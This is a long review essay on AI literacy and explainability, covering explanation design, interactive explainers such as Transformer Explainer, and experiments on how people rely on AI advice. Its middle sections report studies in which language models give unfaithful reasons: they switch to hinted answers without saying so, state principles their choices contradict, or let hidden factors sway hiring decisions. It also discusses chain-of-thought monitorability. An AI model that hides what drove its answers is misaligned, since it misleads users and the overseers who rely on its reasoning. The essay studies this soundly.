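A person who has just been refused a loan may not want a lesson in how AI works. *Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design Resources* (Kelley and Woodruff, 2023) illustrates this with an invented app called Navigator, which pays boaters for the routes they share. The app suspends a kayaker's most profitable route over "safety concerns". The kayaker, Britni, needs to know what the problem is and how to contest the suspension, and a general account of how the app assesses routes would get in her way.

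Kelley and Woodruff, who work on explanation and AI literacy at Google, think most AI systems are too complicated to explain in a single moment, so they would spread the information over three places.

| Where | What belongs there | At the toy bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the moment of a decision | Only what the person needs to interpret the decision and respond to it | "Your debts cost you 6 points. Check these three facts, or ask for a review." |
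| Elsewhere in the product | Background, given at sign-up, at the first use of a feature, after an error or in a regular summary | A screen before the application form, explaining that the score is an estimate based on past borrowers |
| Outside the product | Help pages, videos, school lessons | A lesson that compares a loan model with a spam filter |

The second row helps with the first, because someone who has read in advance what kinds of mistakes a product makes will find it easier to recognise and correct one. The third row matters most for transfer, because a teacher can easily compare a bank's AI system with a spam filter, while the bank has little reason to discuss spam filters.

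To help product teams decide what to include, Kelley and Woodruff drew up a rubric listing 22 pieces of information that users may need at some point. They based it on real and fictional products and refined it by trying it out on many real ones. The items include whether people monitor the system's decisions or can override them, how the system handles poor results (such as decisions based on missing or out-of-date facts), and how the company makes money from the product, which none of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies mentions.

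All three would have helped the loan applicant. She would have known that an officer could change the result and that the threshold depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose. She might also have wondered whether "one year with current employer" was a fair description of her three years in the laundry.

A team could cover all 22 items in the checklist on a help page that few users open, so completing the checklist does not ensure that anyone learns the information. The evidence for Kelley and Woodruff's materials comes from the designers and developers who attended their workshops. They said that the materials changed how they thought about explanation and gave them more empathy for users. The article contains no data on whether users of the resulting products understood more.

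### How makers judge their explainers

Many AI lessons that are not part of a product are interactive explainers, web pages that teach an AI technique by letting people manipulate it. In *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, Sneirson, Chai and Howley surveyed 33 people who had made such pages and interviewed nine of them. All 33 had contributed to a workshop on visualising AI between 2018 and 2021.

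The makers set ambitious learning goals. Of the 25 they wrote, only two concerned plain facts, while nine, the most in any category, concerned how people think about their own thinking. One maker hoped that users would "more effectively question what different algorithms they interact with are doing", which would require them to transfer what they learned to algorithms that the page does not cover.

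They were much less sure how to tell whether they had succeeded. Six of the nine interviewees mentioned praise and public response as a measure. One said that "people like them on Twitter and that seems good", and several said they relied on this because they had no formal measure. Popularity does show that a page is attractive, which matters when nobody has to read it, but not whether readers went on to question other algorithms.

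Sneirson and colleagues think makers could evaluate their pages more easily if they wrote down learning objectives. Several of the nine interviewees worried that this would spoil the freedom to explore, which seven of them considered important. Learning objectives and free exploration are compatible if the objective is something like "can predict what will happen when the threshold rises", because a user can reach it by playing with a slider. The survey may not represent explainers for lay people. Only 33 of the 73 makers with available contact details took part, and the pages in the sample included one on hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that few lay people will look up.

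In *Designing Interactive Explainable AI Tools for Algorithmic Literacy and Transparency*, Bhat and Long (2024) designed three web tools for lay adults. The tools are about ideas such as edge detection, which finds the outlines of objects in a picture, and confidence thresholds, which determine how sure a system must be before it acts on a result. Forty-two people tried the tools, and participants reported afterward that they were more familiar with AI concepts and more confident about them.

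These are self-ratings, and the paper's abstract mentions no comparison group or knowledge test scores, so the result is weak evidence that anyone learned much. Thresholds are still a promising subject because so many systems use them. Researchers could test for transfer by asking participants what would happen if the letting agent lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40. The correct answer is that more tenants would get a flat, both reliable and unreliable.

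### A language model, one step at a time

The most thoroughly evaluated of these tools is about the technology behind chatbots. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, describe a free web page that shows how a transformer, the kind of neural network in most large language models, chooses the next word. It contains a working copy of GPT-2, a 2019 model small enough to run inside a web browser, so users can type their own sentence and watch what happens to it:

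1. The page splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Data visualization empowers" becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".
2. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token and adds information about the token's position.
3. In a step called attention, each token gathers information from the ones before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The better one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value the model adds in. In "The river burst its bank", this lets "river" affect how the model represents "bank".
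4. A further calculation transforms each token's numbers separately. The model then repeats the third and fourth steps many times, with different weights each time.
5. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the page picks one token.

The page shows all this gradually, much as Long and Magerko suggest. Users first see coloured bands running from their sentence to the likely next words. They can click on attention to see the calculation in stages, then point at a cell in a grid to see its number.

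The last step is the most interactive. A slider sets the temperature, and the page divides the scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. In an example from the paper, a low temperature gives "visualize" a 73% chance and "create" 16%. At a high temperature, they have 22% and 21%, so the choice is close to random.

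Cho and colleagues wanted users to see that temperature only changes probabilities, because people often describe it as a control for creativity. At least one participant in their evaluation liked the temperature slider but still described it as "how much creativity I want it to have". This may have been shorthand, or the participant may still have believed that temperature controls creativity.

Revealing things gradually did not give some users enough guidance. In a trial with 145 people, 74% preferred an early version of the tool to a blog post, but some did not know what to look at first. Cho and colleagues therefore added a 20-page guide in a corner of the screen that tells users what to click and highlights the part it is describing. Users in the later evaluation rated this guide the most useful feature.

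### What did its users learn?

Cho and colleagues presented the main evaluation at the CHI conference in April 2026. They randomly assigned 90 people to study either Transformer Explainer, a well-known illustrated blog post or a popular video series for up to 45 minutes. The researchers had cut the blog post and videos to the same topics. Participants then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back at the material, and the questions covered only what all three taught.

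People who had used the tool got 73.3% of the questions right, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than both other groups.

| Measure | Tool compared with blog post | Tool compared with videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven questions | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
| Overall structure of the model | No significant difference reported | Higher (p = 0.026) |
| Attention | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.056) | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.056) |
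| How the model chooses the next token | Higher (p = 0.011) | No significant difference reported |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.006) | About the same |

The people who watched the videos thought they understood as much as the tool's users did, but they scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth presentation may give viewers a false sense of understanding, like the one Chromik and colleagues found. Typing a sentence and getting an unexpected result may give people a better idea of what they do not yet know.

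The tool's users also did comparatively badly on the fourth step in the list above, the only topic on the page without an interactive feature. This fits the idea that interaction helps people learn, but the topic could also be harder or less interesting than the others.

The advantage over the other two groups is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Cho and colleagues tested only whether the tool did better, not whether it did worse, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. Testing for both would roughly double the p-values for the whole quiz to 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. A more serious concern is that they excluded 38 of the 128 original participants, for reasons such as spending too little time on the material or answering simple questions about it wrongly. If the tool put off more of the less motivated people than the videos did, those who remained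 in its group would have done better on any quiz.

The evaluation also can't show how much people learned. Nobody took the quiz beforehand, and there was no comparison group that studied nothing, so some of the right answers may have come from guessing or prior knowledge. All the participants had said they were interested in how AI generates text but didn't understand it, and 30% had a background in computer science or information technology. Lay people who have never wondered how a chatbot works might do worse, or not finish the guide.

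The biggest limitation for AI literacy is that the quiz covered the parts of a transformer, such as why the model has several attention calculations side by side, but not where the weights came from, who rates a chatbot's answers, or why a fluent answer can be false. A person could answer all seven questions correctly and still trust a chatbot's invented voter guide. The tool may help correct the common belief that a chatbot looks up answers in a database, because users watch GPT-2 build a sentence token by token. Researchers could test this by asking users the Searchlight poll's question about what a chatbot is doing when it responds.

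GPT-2 is also simpler than the chatbots people use now. It cannot search the web, and no human raters shaped its answers. Cho and colleagues chose it partly because its structure resembles that of later models, so the five steps also apply to a current chatbot. But knowing about tokens and temperature would not help the applicant question the tenant-screening program's score of 41.

Far more people have used the tool than took part in the evaluation. Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human* reports more than 563,000 users. Few AI courses reach that many people, but the figure does not show how many users stayed longer than a minute.

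### No test inside an everyday product

None of these studies shows that an explanation inside an everyday product raises people's scores on a general AI literacy test, or that learning about one AI system helps people judge a different one. Cho and colleagues gave their quiz straight after the lesson and acknowledge that they did not measure transfer or whether people remembered anything weeks later.

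A company with a popular product could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could give a random half of its new users the kinds of explanations that Kelley and Woodruff recommend, spread over several months, and leave the product unchanged for the rest. A month after the last explanation, both groups would take a short test such as Hornberger and colleagues' AILIT-S.

The experiment would need many more people than the 30 who used Transformer Explainer in the evaluation. Suppose the explanations raised AI literacy by a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person above about 58% of the others. With a perfectly precise test, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. AILIT-S is less precise, with an alpha of 0.61, so they would need about 640. The two groups together would still be a tiny share of a large product's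 users.

Since AILIT-S has only one question on the human role, the researchers should add a few about an unfamiliar system, such as who could change a tenant-screening program's pass mark. Their results should also include everyone in the half that was offered the explanations, even people who never opened them. Otherwise they would compare the most curious users in one half with all the users in the other.

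## Can chatbots explain themselves to their users?

A chatbot would complicate that experiment, because its explanations depend on what each user asks. This is also its main attraction. A web page can't answer a question its makers did not expect, while a chatbot nearly always produces an answer, including to questions about AI and about itself. The refused loan applicant might ask a chatbot three different things:

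- "How do banks use computers to decide on loans?" This is a question about AI in general, and she can compare the answer with a textbook or a website.
- "What does this chart from my bank mean?" Here the chatbot puts another model's explanation into plain words, and she can compare the words with the chart.
- "Why did you advise me to appeal?" Now she wants the reasons for the chatbot's own answer, and she has nothing to compare them with.

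All three answers appear in the same window and the same confident style, so she may not notice that she has less reason to trust the last one.

### Putting a chart into words

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested whether text from a language model makes XAI charts seem clearer. In August 2026 they showed 128 people seven scenarios, including a credit decision, a patient's risk of death and a faulty circuit board, with charts from five XAI methods. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the chart image and some background on the model behind the chart. The text for the circuit board said that yellow areas had strongly influenced the model's decision and that inspectors should look for a missing or misaligned part on the left side.

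People then rated two statements from 1 to 5. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to about 4.02. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios.

The researchers did not ask any questions that had right answers, so the experiment does not show that anyone understood the models better. They recommend comprehension tests for future work and acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding like the one Chromik and colleagues found.

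Some details of the experiment support this. People spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many probably skimmed the text. The circuit-board text also included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised the share of defects inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. Reading this could increase people's trust without helping them read the heatmap. More trust is good only when the prediction is right, and the experiment did not compare people's trust in right and wrong predictions.

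Nearly 60% of the participants said they used XAI tools at least once a week, so they were not typical lay people either, although those who used the tools least gained the most from the text. The evidence is better for TalkToModel, which lets people question a machine learning model in ordinary language. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites research in which the system improved people's performance on objective tasks.

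A chatbot can also distort a sound explanation when putting it into words. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that a language model may over-interpret an XAI output, leave out parts of it or invent causes. Suppose the bank's chart shows that, compared with the average applicant, her debts lowered her score by 3 points and her short time in the job lowered it by 2. A chatbot might write, "The bank refused your application because of your debts." This is easier to read than the chart, but it leaves out her time in the job, so she would have no reason to check that entry, the only one on her form that misrepresents her.

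Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argue their case without an experiment, still want to use language models this way because the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for lay people to follow. They suggest restricting what the model may write and then checking its text. For the bank's chart, a few lines of ordinary code could check that the text mentions both inputs and gives the right number for each.

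### Where a chatbot's reasons come from

When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN looked up the rule it was using and printed it. A chatbot has no such rule to look up. If the applicant asks why it advised her to appeal, the model predicts a likely reply, just as it did when it gave the advice. The model draws on some of its earlier calculations when it processes the conversation, so its reply could contain something true about them, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

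Ratings from people do not ensure this either. Raters can judge whether a reason sounds sensible, but they can't see what produced the answer. XAI researchers therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which matches how the system reached its result. Herrewijnen and colleagues call language models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

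Many chatbots now write out some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can build on it. In a long calculation, for instance, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for the task, but also that models can keep generating reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

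### Do the stated reasons match what changed the answer?

Researchers cannot read the cause of an answer from a model's weights, so they change part of a question and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to explain a mistake by Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The researchers gave it a program that picks a random number from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range as 2 to 9. The programmer had named two inputs "max" and "min", although the code does not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused it.

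In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasons help to predict what it will answer next. In one of their questions, four men would die if a car went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died again. Anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on. Chatbots' answers vary, so one pair of answers could be a fluke, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

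To go beyond single cases, the researchers had five language models predict how 18 models would answer questions about health, business and ethics. Each predictor received the model's answer to a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. Adding the explanations reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. For example, a predictor that improved from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 79 would make 21 errors instead of 30, a 30% reduction.

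However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors. The predictors were AI models, so lay people might do better or worse with the same explanations.

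Unfaithful reasons could hide unfair treatment if a bank let a language model decide on loans. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests decisions on loans, job applications and university admissions for factors that sway a model but do not appear in its reasoning. It reports such factors in the hiring decisions.

Asking a chatbot about itself makes more sense if a model can explain its own answers better than another model can, but two studies found little or no such advantage. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and it also fell slightly for the other families. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. If either result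 holds, a user would learn nearly as much by asking a second chatbot to explain the first one's answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

People often let a chatbot know what answer they expect. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models acknowledge the influence of such hints. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. The reasoning acknowledged hints from stolen answer keys more often (79%) than the professor's opinion (54%).

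Users may see much less than this, because the reasoning is often longer than the answer and some products do not show it in full. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer also has less room for it. Suppose the applicant writes that her brother-in-law thinks banks never have to give reasons, and the chatbot agrees. Its answer may cite a law and not mention the brother-in-law, even if the chatbot would have answered differently had she left out his opinion.

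These percentages are only a rough measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and can mention a hint that had no influence. For example, a hint might lead a model to generate arguments for option B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The percentages also depend on how the responses are scored, since Young's second method put the average at 83% instead of 70%.

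A user can also ask what would have changed the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to give trivial or misleading replies to this question. At the toy bank, where the applicant needs an income of 50,000, "an income of 200,000" would be trivial because it is far more than she needs, and "an income of 45,000" would be misleading because she would still score only 4 points. Larger models seem to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling of a model's size came with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of suggested changes that altered its decision. But Young found no clear link between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints.

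Nobody can reliably rank today's chatbots on how faithfully they explain themselves. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that the leading developers have no standard tests and mostly use their own private ones. They also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. If written reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it to complete a task, such progress could make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.

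### What makes people accept an answer?

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer even when nobody asks for them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation in the everyday sense. The details give reasons why the answer is correct, which may have nothing to do with why the model produced it. Users sometimes confuse the two. One participant complained that the chatbot's one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion".

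Theta was a fictional chatbot that 308 US adults used to answer eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither, and recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
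| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

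Explanations could still do more good than harm if a chatbot is usually right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, they would get about 72% of the questions right with explanations and 63% without. But they would also catch fewer of the chatbot's mistakes when it gave explanations.

Sources helped, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also found these links relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides.

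Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers that were contradicted by their own explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

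### A chatbot as a tutor

A chatbot can teach in ways that a chart or an interactive explainer can't. On the day she has a question, the applicant can tell the chatbot that she doesn't know what a model is, ask for an example about rent instead of loans, and rephrase her question when she gets lost. She can also ask how the letting agent's program might resemble the bank's, a comparison that people may not make on their own.

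*Explanations as Dialogues* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an exchange over several turns rather than a single output. In one of its scenarios, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and a tutoring program repeats the same explanation each time. She has trouble deciding which term to isolate first, which a human tutor might discover by asking what she thinks went wrong. In another scenario, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app to explain its concern and receives blood pressure averages and a "medication adherence score". She puts her phone down and does not mention the concern to her doctor.

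The paper suggests that such systems should spread information over several turns, invite questions, and use the earlier conversation to adjust their wording and timing. It also recommends testing explanations within real conversations. These remain proposals because the paper reports no experiment of its own.

In another of the paper's scenarios, a travel assistant justifies its suggestion by mentioning that the user has a child and likes the outdoors. The user is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts led to the suggestion or whether the assistant generated a suitable reason afterwards. To teach well, a chatbot also needs to remember what a student has said and adapt to her, but these abilities can make a false explanation more convincing.

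A convincing explanation may also stop people from asking more. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or sources, 71% of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it added an explanation. The drop was almost as large (from 65% to 28%) when the answer was wrong and participants still had reason to ask more.

Asking a chatbot follow-up questions does not always help, either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts such as "Explain like I'm five". Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Most of their first answers were already right, and all three changes were from wrong to right, so the prompts did no visible harm. But confidence often rose when the answer had not improved.

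The risk depends on what a person wants to learn. If the applicant asks what training data is, the chatbot's mistakes will be ordinary factual errors, which she can catch by checking a good source. If she wants to know why it advised her to appeal, she would learn more by testing it as the researchers did than by asking it. She could ask for advice again in several new conversations, leaving out her remark that she was already keen to appeal. She would need to repeat the test because the answers vary by chance. If the advice usually changes, her remark affected the advice, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

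## Do people who know more about AI use it better?

When the applicant tests a chatbot's advice to appeal, she is acting on her knowledge that chatbots' stated reasons may have little to do with their answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states the assumption behind much teaching about AI, which is that people who learn how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail will make better decisions about when to rely on them. This is probably the main practical reason for wanting users to be AI literate. But people who know that an AI system makes mistakes may still not recognise one when it happens, and in several experiments, people who were taught about AI did not use it any better afterwards.

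### Appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot the same ten yes-or-no questions about loans. It gets seven right and three wrong, and anyone who rejects its advice gives the opposite answer.

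| User | Right advice followed (out of 7) | Wrong advice followed (out of 3) | Correct answers (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows everything | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Follows nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Follows only the right advice | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The person who follows nothing never overrelies, but she gets the lowest score. If the person who follows everything takes a lesson on AI's mistakes, becomes suspicious and rejects half of the advice at random, she will on average follow 1.5 pieces of wrong advice instead of 3, which halves her overreliance. But she will also reject half of the right advice, so her score will fall from 7 to 5. A researcher who counted only the wrong advice she followed would mistakenly conclude that the lesson had helped her.

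Experiments usually separate these effects by having people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it, so they look at the disagreements. They calculate how often people accept right advice (*A*) and how often they resist wrong advice (*R*). If the advice is right in a share *q* of the disagreements, people make the right choice in a share *qA* + (1 − *q*)*R* of them. A lesson that lowers *A* and raises *R* can therefore help people who use a poor system but harm people who use a good one.

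### Lessons before a task

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, gave lay people short tutorials before they made decisions with the help of a machine learning model. Some tutorials were interactive, and some covered the specific model people would use. A tutorial with both features reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task. No tutorial changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model. This makes sense because people who suspect the model is wrong still need a better answer of their own.

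In a 2023 experiment, Marc Pinski, Martin Adam and Alexander Benlian asked 111 people to classify eight pictures. For each picture, people chose one of five categories, such as similar breeds of dog, and then decided whether their own answer or an AI system's should count. Before starting, 56 of them read a short text about what people and AI do well and badly at this task, and summarised it in two sentences. The other 55 started without reading it.

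People who had read the text delegated 62.3% of the pictures, compared with 48.2% in the other group. More delegation was associated with better results. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who delegated every picture would get about 21 percentage points more right than someone who delegated none. The researchers do not report whether the group that read the text got more pictures right, but their figures imply a gain of about 3 percentage points (0.141 × 21), or one extra picture for every four people.

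This result doesn't show that people learned when to delegate. The researchers picked pictures that are hard for people, who got only 28% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Almost anything that made people delegate more, even an advertisement for the AI, was therefore likely to raise their scores. A better test would have also included pictures that people recognise easily and the AI gets wrong.

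Pinski and his co-authors argue that the text made people more discerning. Participants rated how well each picture suited a human, and each extra point on the seven-point scale went with 8.2 percentage points less delegation in the group that hadn't read the text and 9.9 in the group that had. The researchers call this difference significant, but it is tiny compared with the margins of error. The usual test on the published figures gives a *z* of about 0.2, and significance requires about 2. The difference for ratings of how well the pictures suited AI is also tiny compared with the margins of error. The finding that people who read the text used the AI more still stands.

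They also said they were less inclined to use AI in future, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Another experiment in the same dissertation found the opposite. Its participants used AiLingo, a phone app that teaches adults about AI, and greater literacy was associated with more positive attitudes and a stronger intention to use AI. Learning about AI evidently doesn't always change people's intentions in the same way, and the effect may depend a lot on what a lesson emphasises.

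### The mushroom hunt

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) compared a lesson about how an AI worked with explanations of its individual decisions. In the study, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt, where they had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. An app identified each mushroom from a picture but sometimes made mistakes. The explanations marked the parts of the picture that had influenced the app and showed similar examples. Participants were split into four groups, which received the explanations, the lesson, both or neither.

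People who had the explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. The lesson had no detectable effect on performance, and neither did people's prior knowledge of AI or mushrooms. If half of the participants received the lesson, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.28 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller one, but the lesson clearly did not greatly improve people's decisions.

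Two later studies used the same task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) found that visitors to an art festival also decided better with explanations, although this time the explanations did not significantly change their trust. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared different types of explanation. Showing similar pictures generally helped most, while a well-known method of marking the important areas of a picture may be less useful than researchers had expected. Explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt the app when it was wrong about a mushroom, or to trust it when it was right.

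That may be why the explanations helped and the lesson did not. Suppose the app calls a mushroom a chanterelle, but the chanterelles it shows for comparison look nothing like it. Any user can see that something is wrong with this answer. A lesson on image recognition would teach users that the app sometimes confuses mushrooms, but it wouldn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

Even people with relevant expertise can follow bad advice. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants accepted wrong recommendations from a machine learning system on tasks that most of them could do correctly alone, even when they could see that the system's confidence was very low and knew enough to understand what this meant. They were not following the system blindly, since they rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The tasks were online scenarios without real consequences, and people might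 take more care when the consequences are real.

### Debugging as training

Practice at finding an AI system's mistakes might work better than reading about them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI system classified each review and highlighted the ten words that most influenced the result. Participants judged ten reviews, then eight more in a training phase, then another ten.

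During training, about three-quarters of the participants debugged the system. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, decided whether the verdict was right, and received feedback on both. For example, they might learn that the system had treated the word "Hotel" as a sign of a fake review, when the word usually doesn't indicate whether a review is fake. The remaining participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

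He and colleagues expected the debuggers to rely on the system more appropriately afterwards. Instead, their results got slightly worse:

| Debuggers | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 64% | 61% |

Neither of the last two rows went up, as at least one should have if the debuggers had become better judges of the AI. They used it less, much as people offered less money for Anthis and colleagues' diagram tool after seeing it fail. However, the training may not have caused the decline. The debuggers' change in reliance did not differ significantly from that of the people who had no feedback, and the experiment took 51 minutes on average, so some participants may have been tired.

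The training examples were also unrepresentative. The system was wrong about four of the eight training reviews, but only 20% of the others. Anyone who took the training as typical would conclude that the system was no better than tossing a coin, even though people could have scored 80% by always agreeing with it. Participants already underestimated the system. Before the training, the debuggers guessed that it had been right about 60% of the time, and their guesses hardly changed afterwards.

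First impressions may matter too. The debuggers who saw the system's errors first had the largest drop in accepting correct advice, from 43% to 29%, although the differences between groups were not significant. Still, He and colleagues advise against introducing people to a system through its weaknesses. It would also help to show errors about as often as they occur, or at least to tell people the true rate.

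### Trials with chatbots

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru tested whether teaching high school students about ChatGPT would make them follow less of its wrong advice. Some students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted about 52% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the right recommendations.

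Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, changed the advice instead of teaching the user. They gave 400 US adults two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and two photographs of jars, in which people had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw one of three versions:

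- One ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The third gave the reasoning without stating the answer, so people had to work it out.

On the logic questions, half of the advice was wrong. The first two columns below show what people did when they disagreed with the advice. The last two show how often they would choose correctly, calculated with the formula given earlier, if the advice were right in half of the disagreements and if it were right in nine out of ten.

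| Advice | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right choice, advice 50% right | Right choice, advice 90% right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Without the answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to accept less of the right advice. If they behaved the same way with a model that is usually right, they would do worse with either version than with plain advice. As models improve, an intervention that mainly makes people more reluctant to accept advice does more harm.

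Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice, and it did so only on the logic questions, not on the jars. That is surprisingly good for one sentence, especially since the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up. But the result is fragile, because it was the only significant one (*p* = 0.04) among 12 comparisons of this kind. Participants also saw the disclaimer just four times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect that users who see the same warning under every answer may learn to ignore it.

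People also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one. Regular chatbot users rated the advice as more helpful and accurate than other people did, but they did not rely on it differently.

### Who wants to use AI?

In the experiments so far, researchers gave people advice, but outside an experiment people first decide whether to use AI at all. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people with lower AI literacy were typically more willing to use AI, contrary to what one might expect. They found this in data from different countries and in six further studies.

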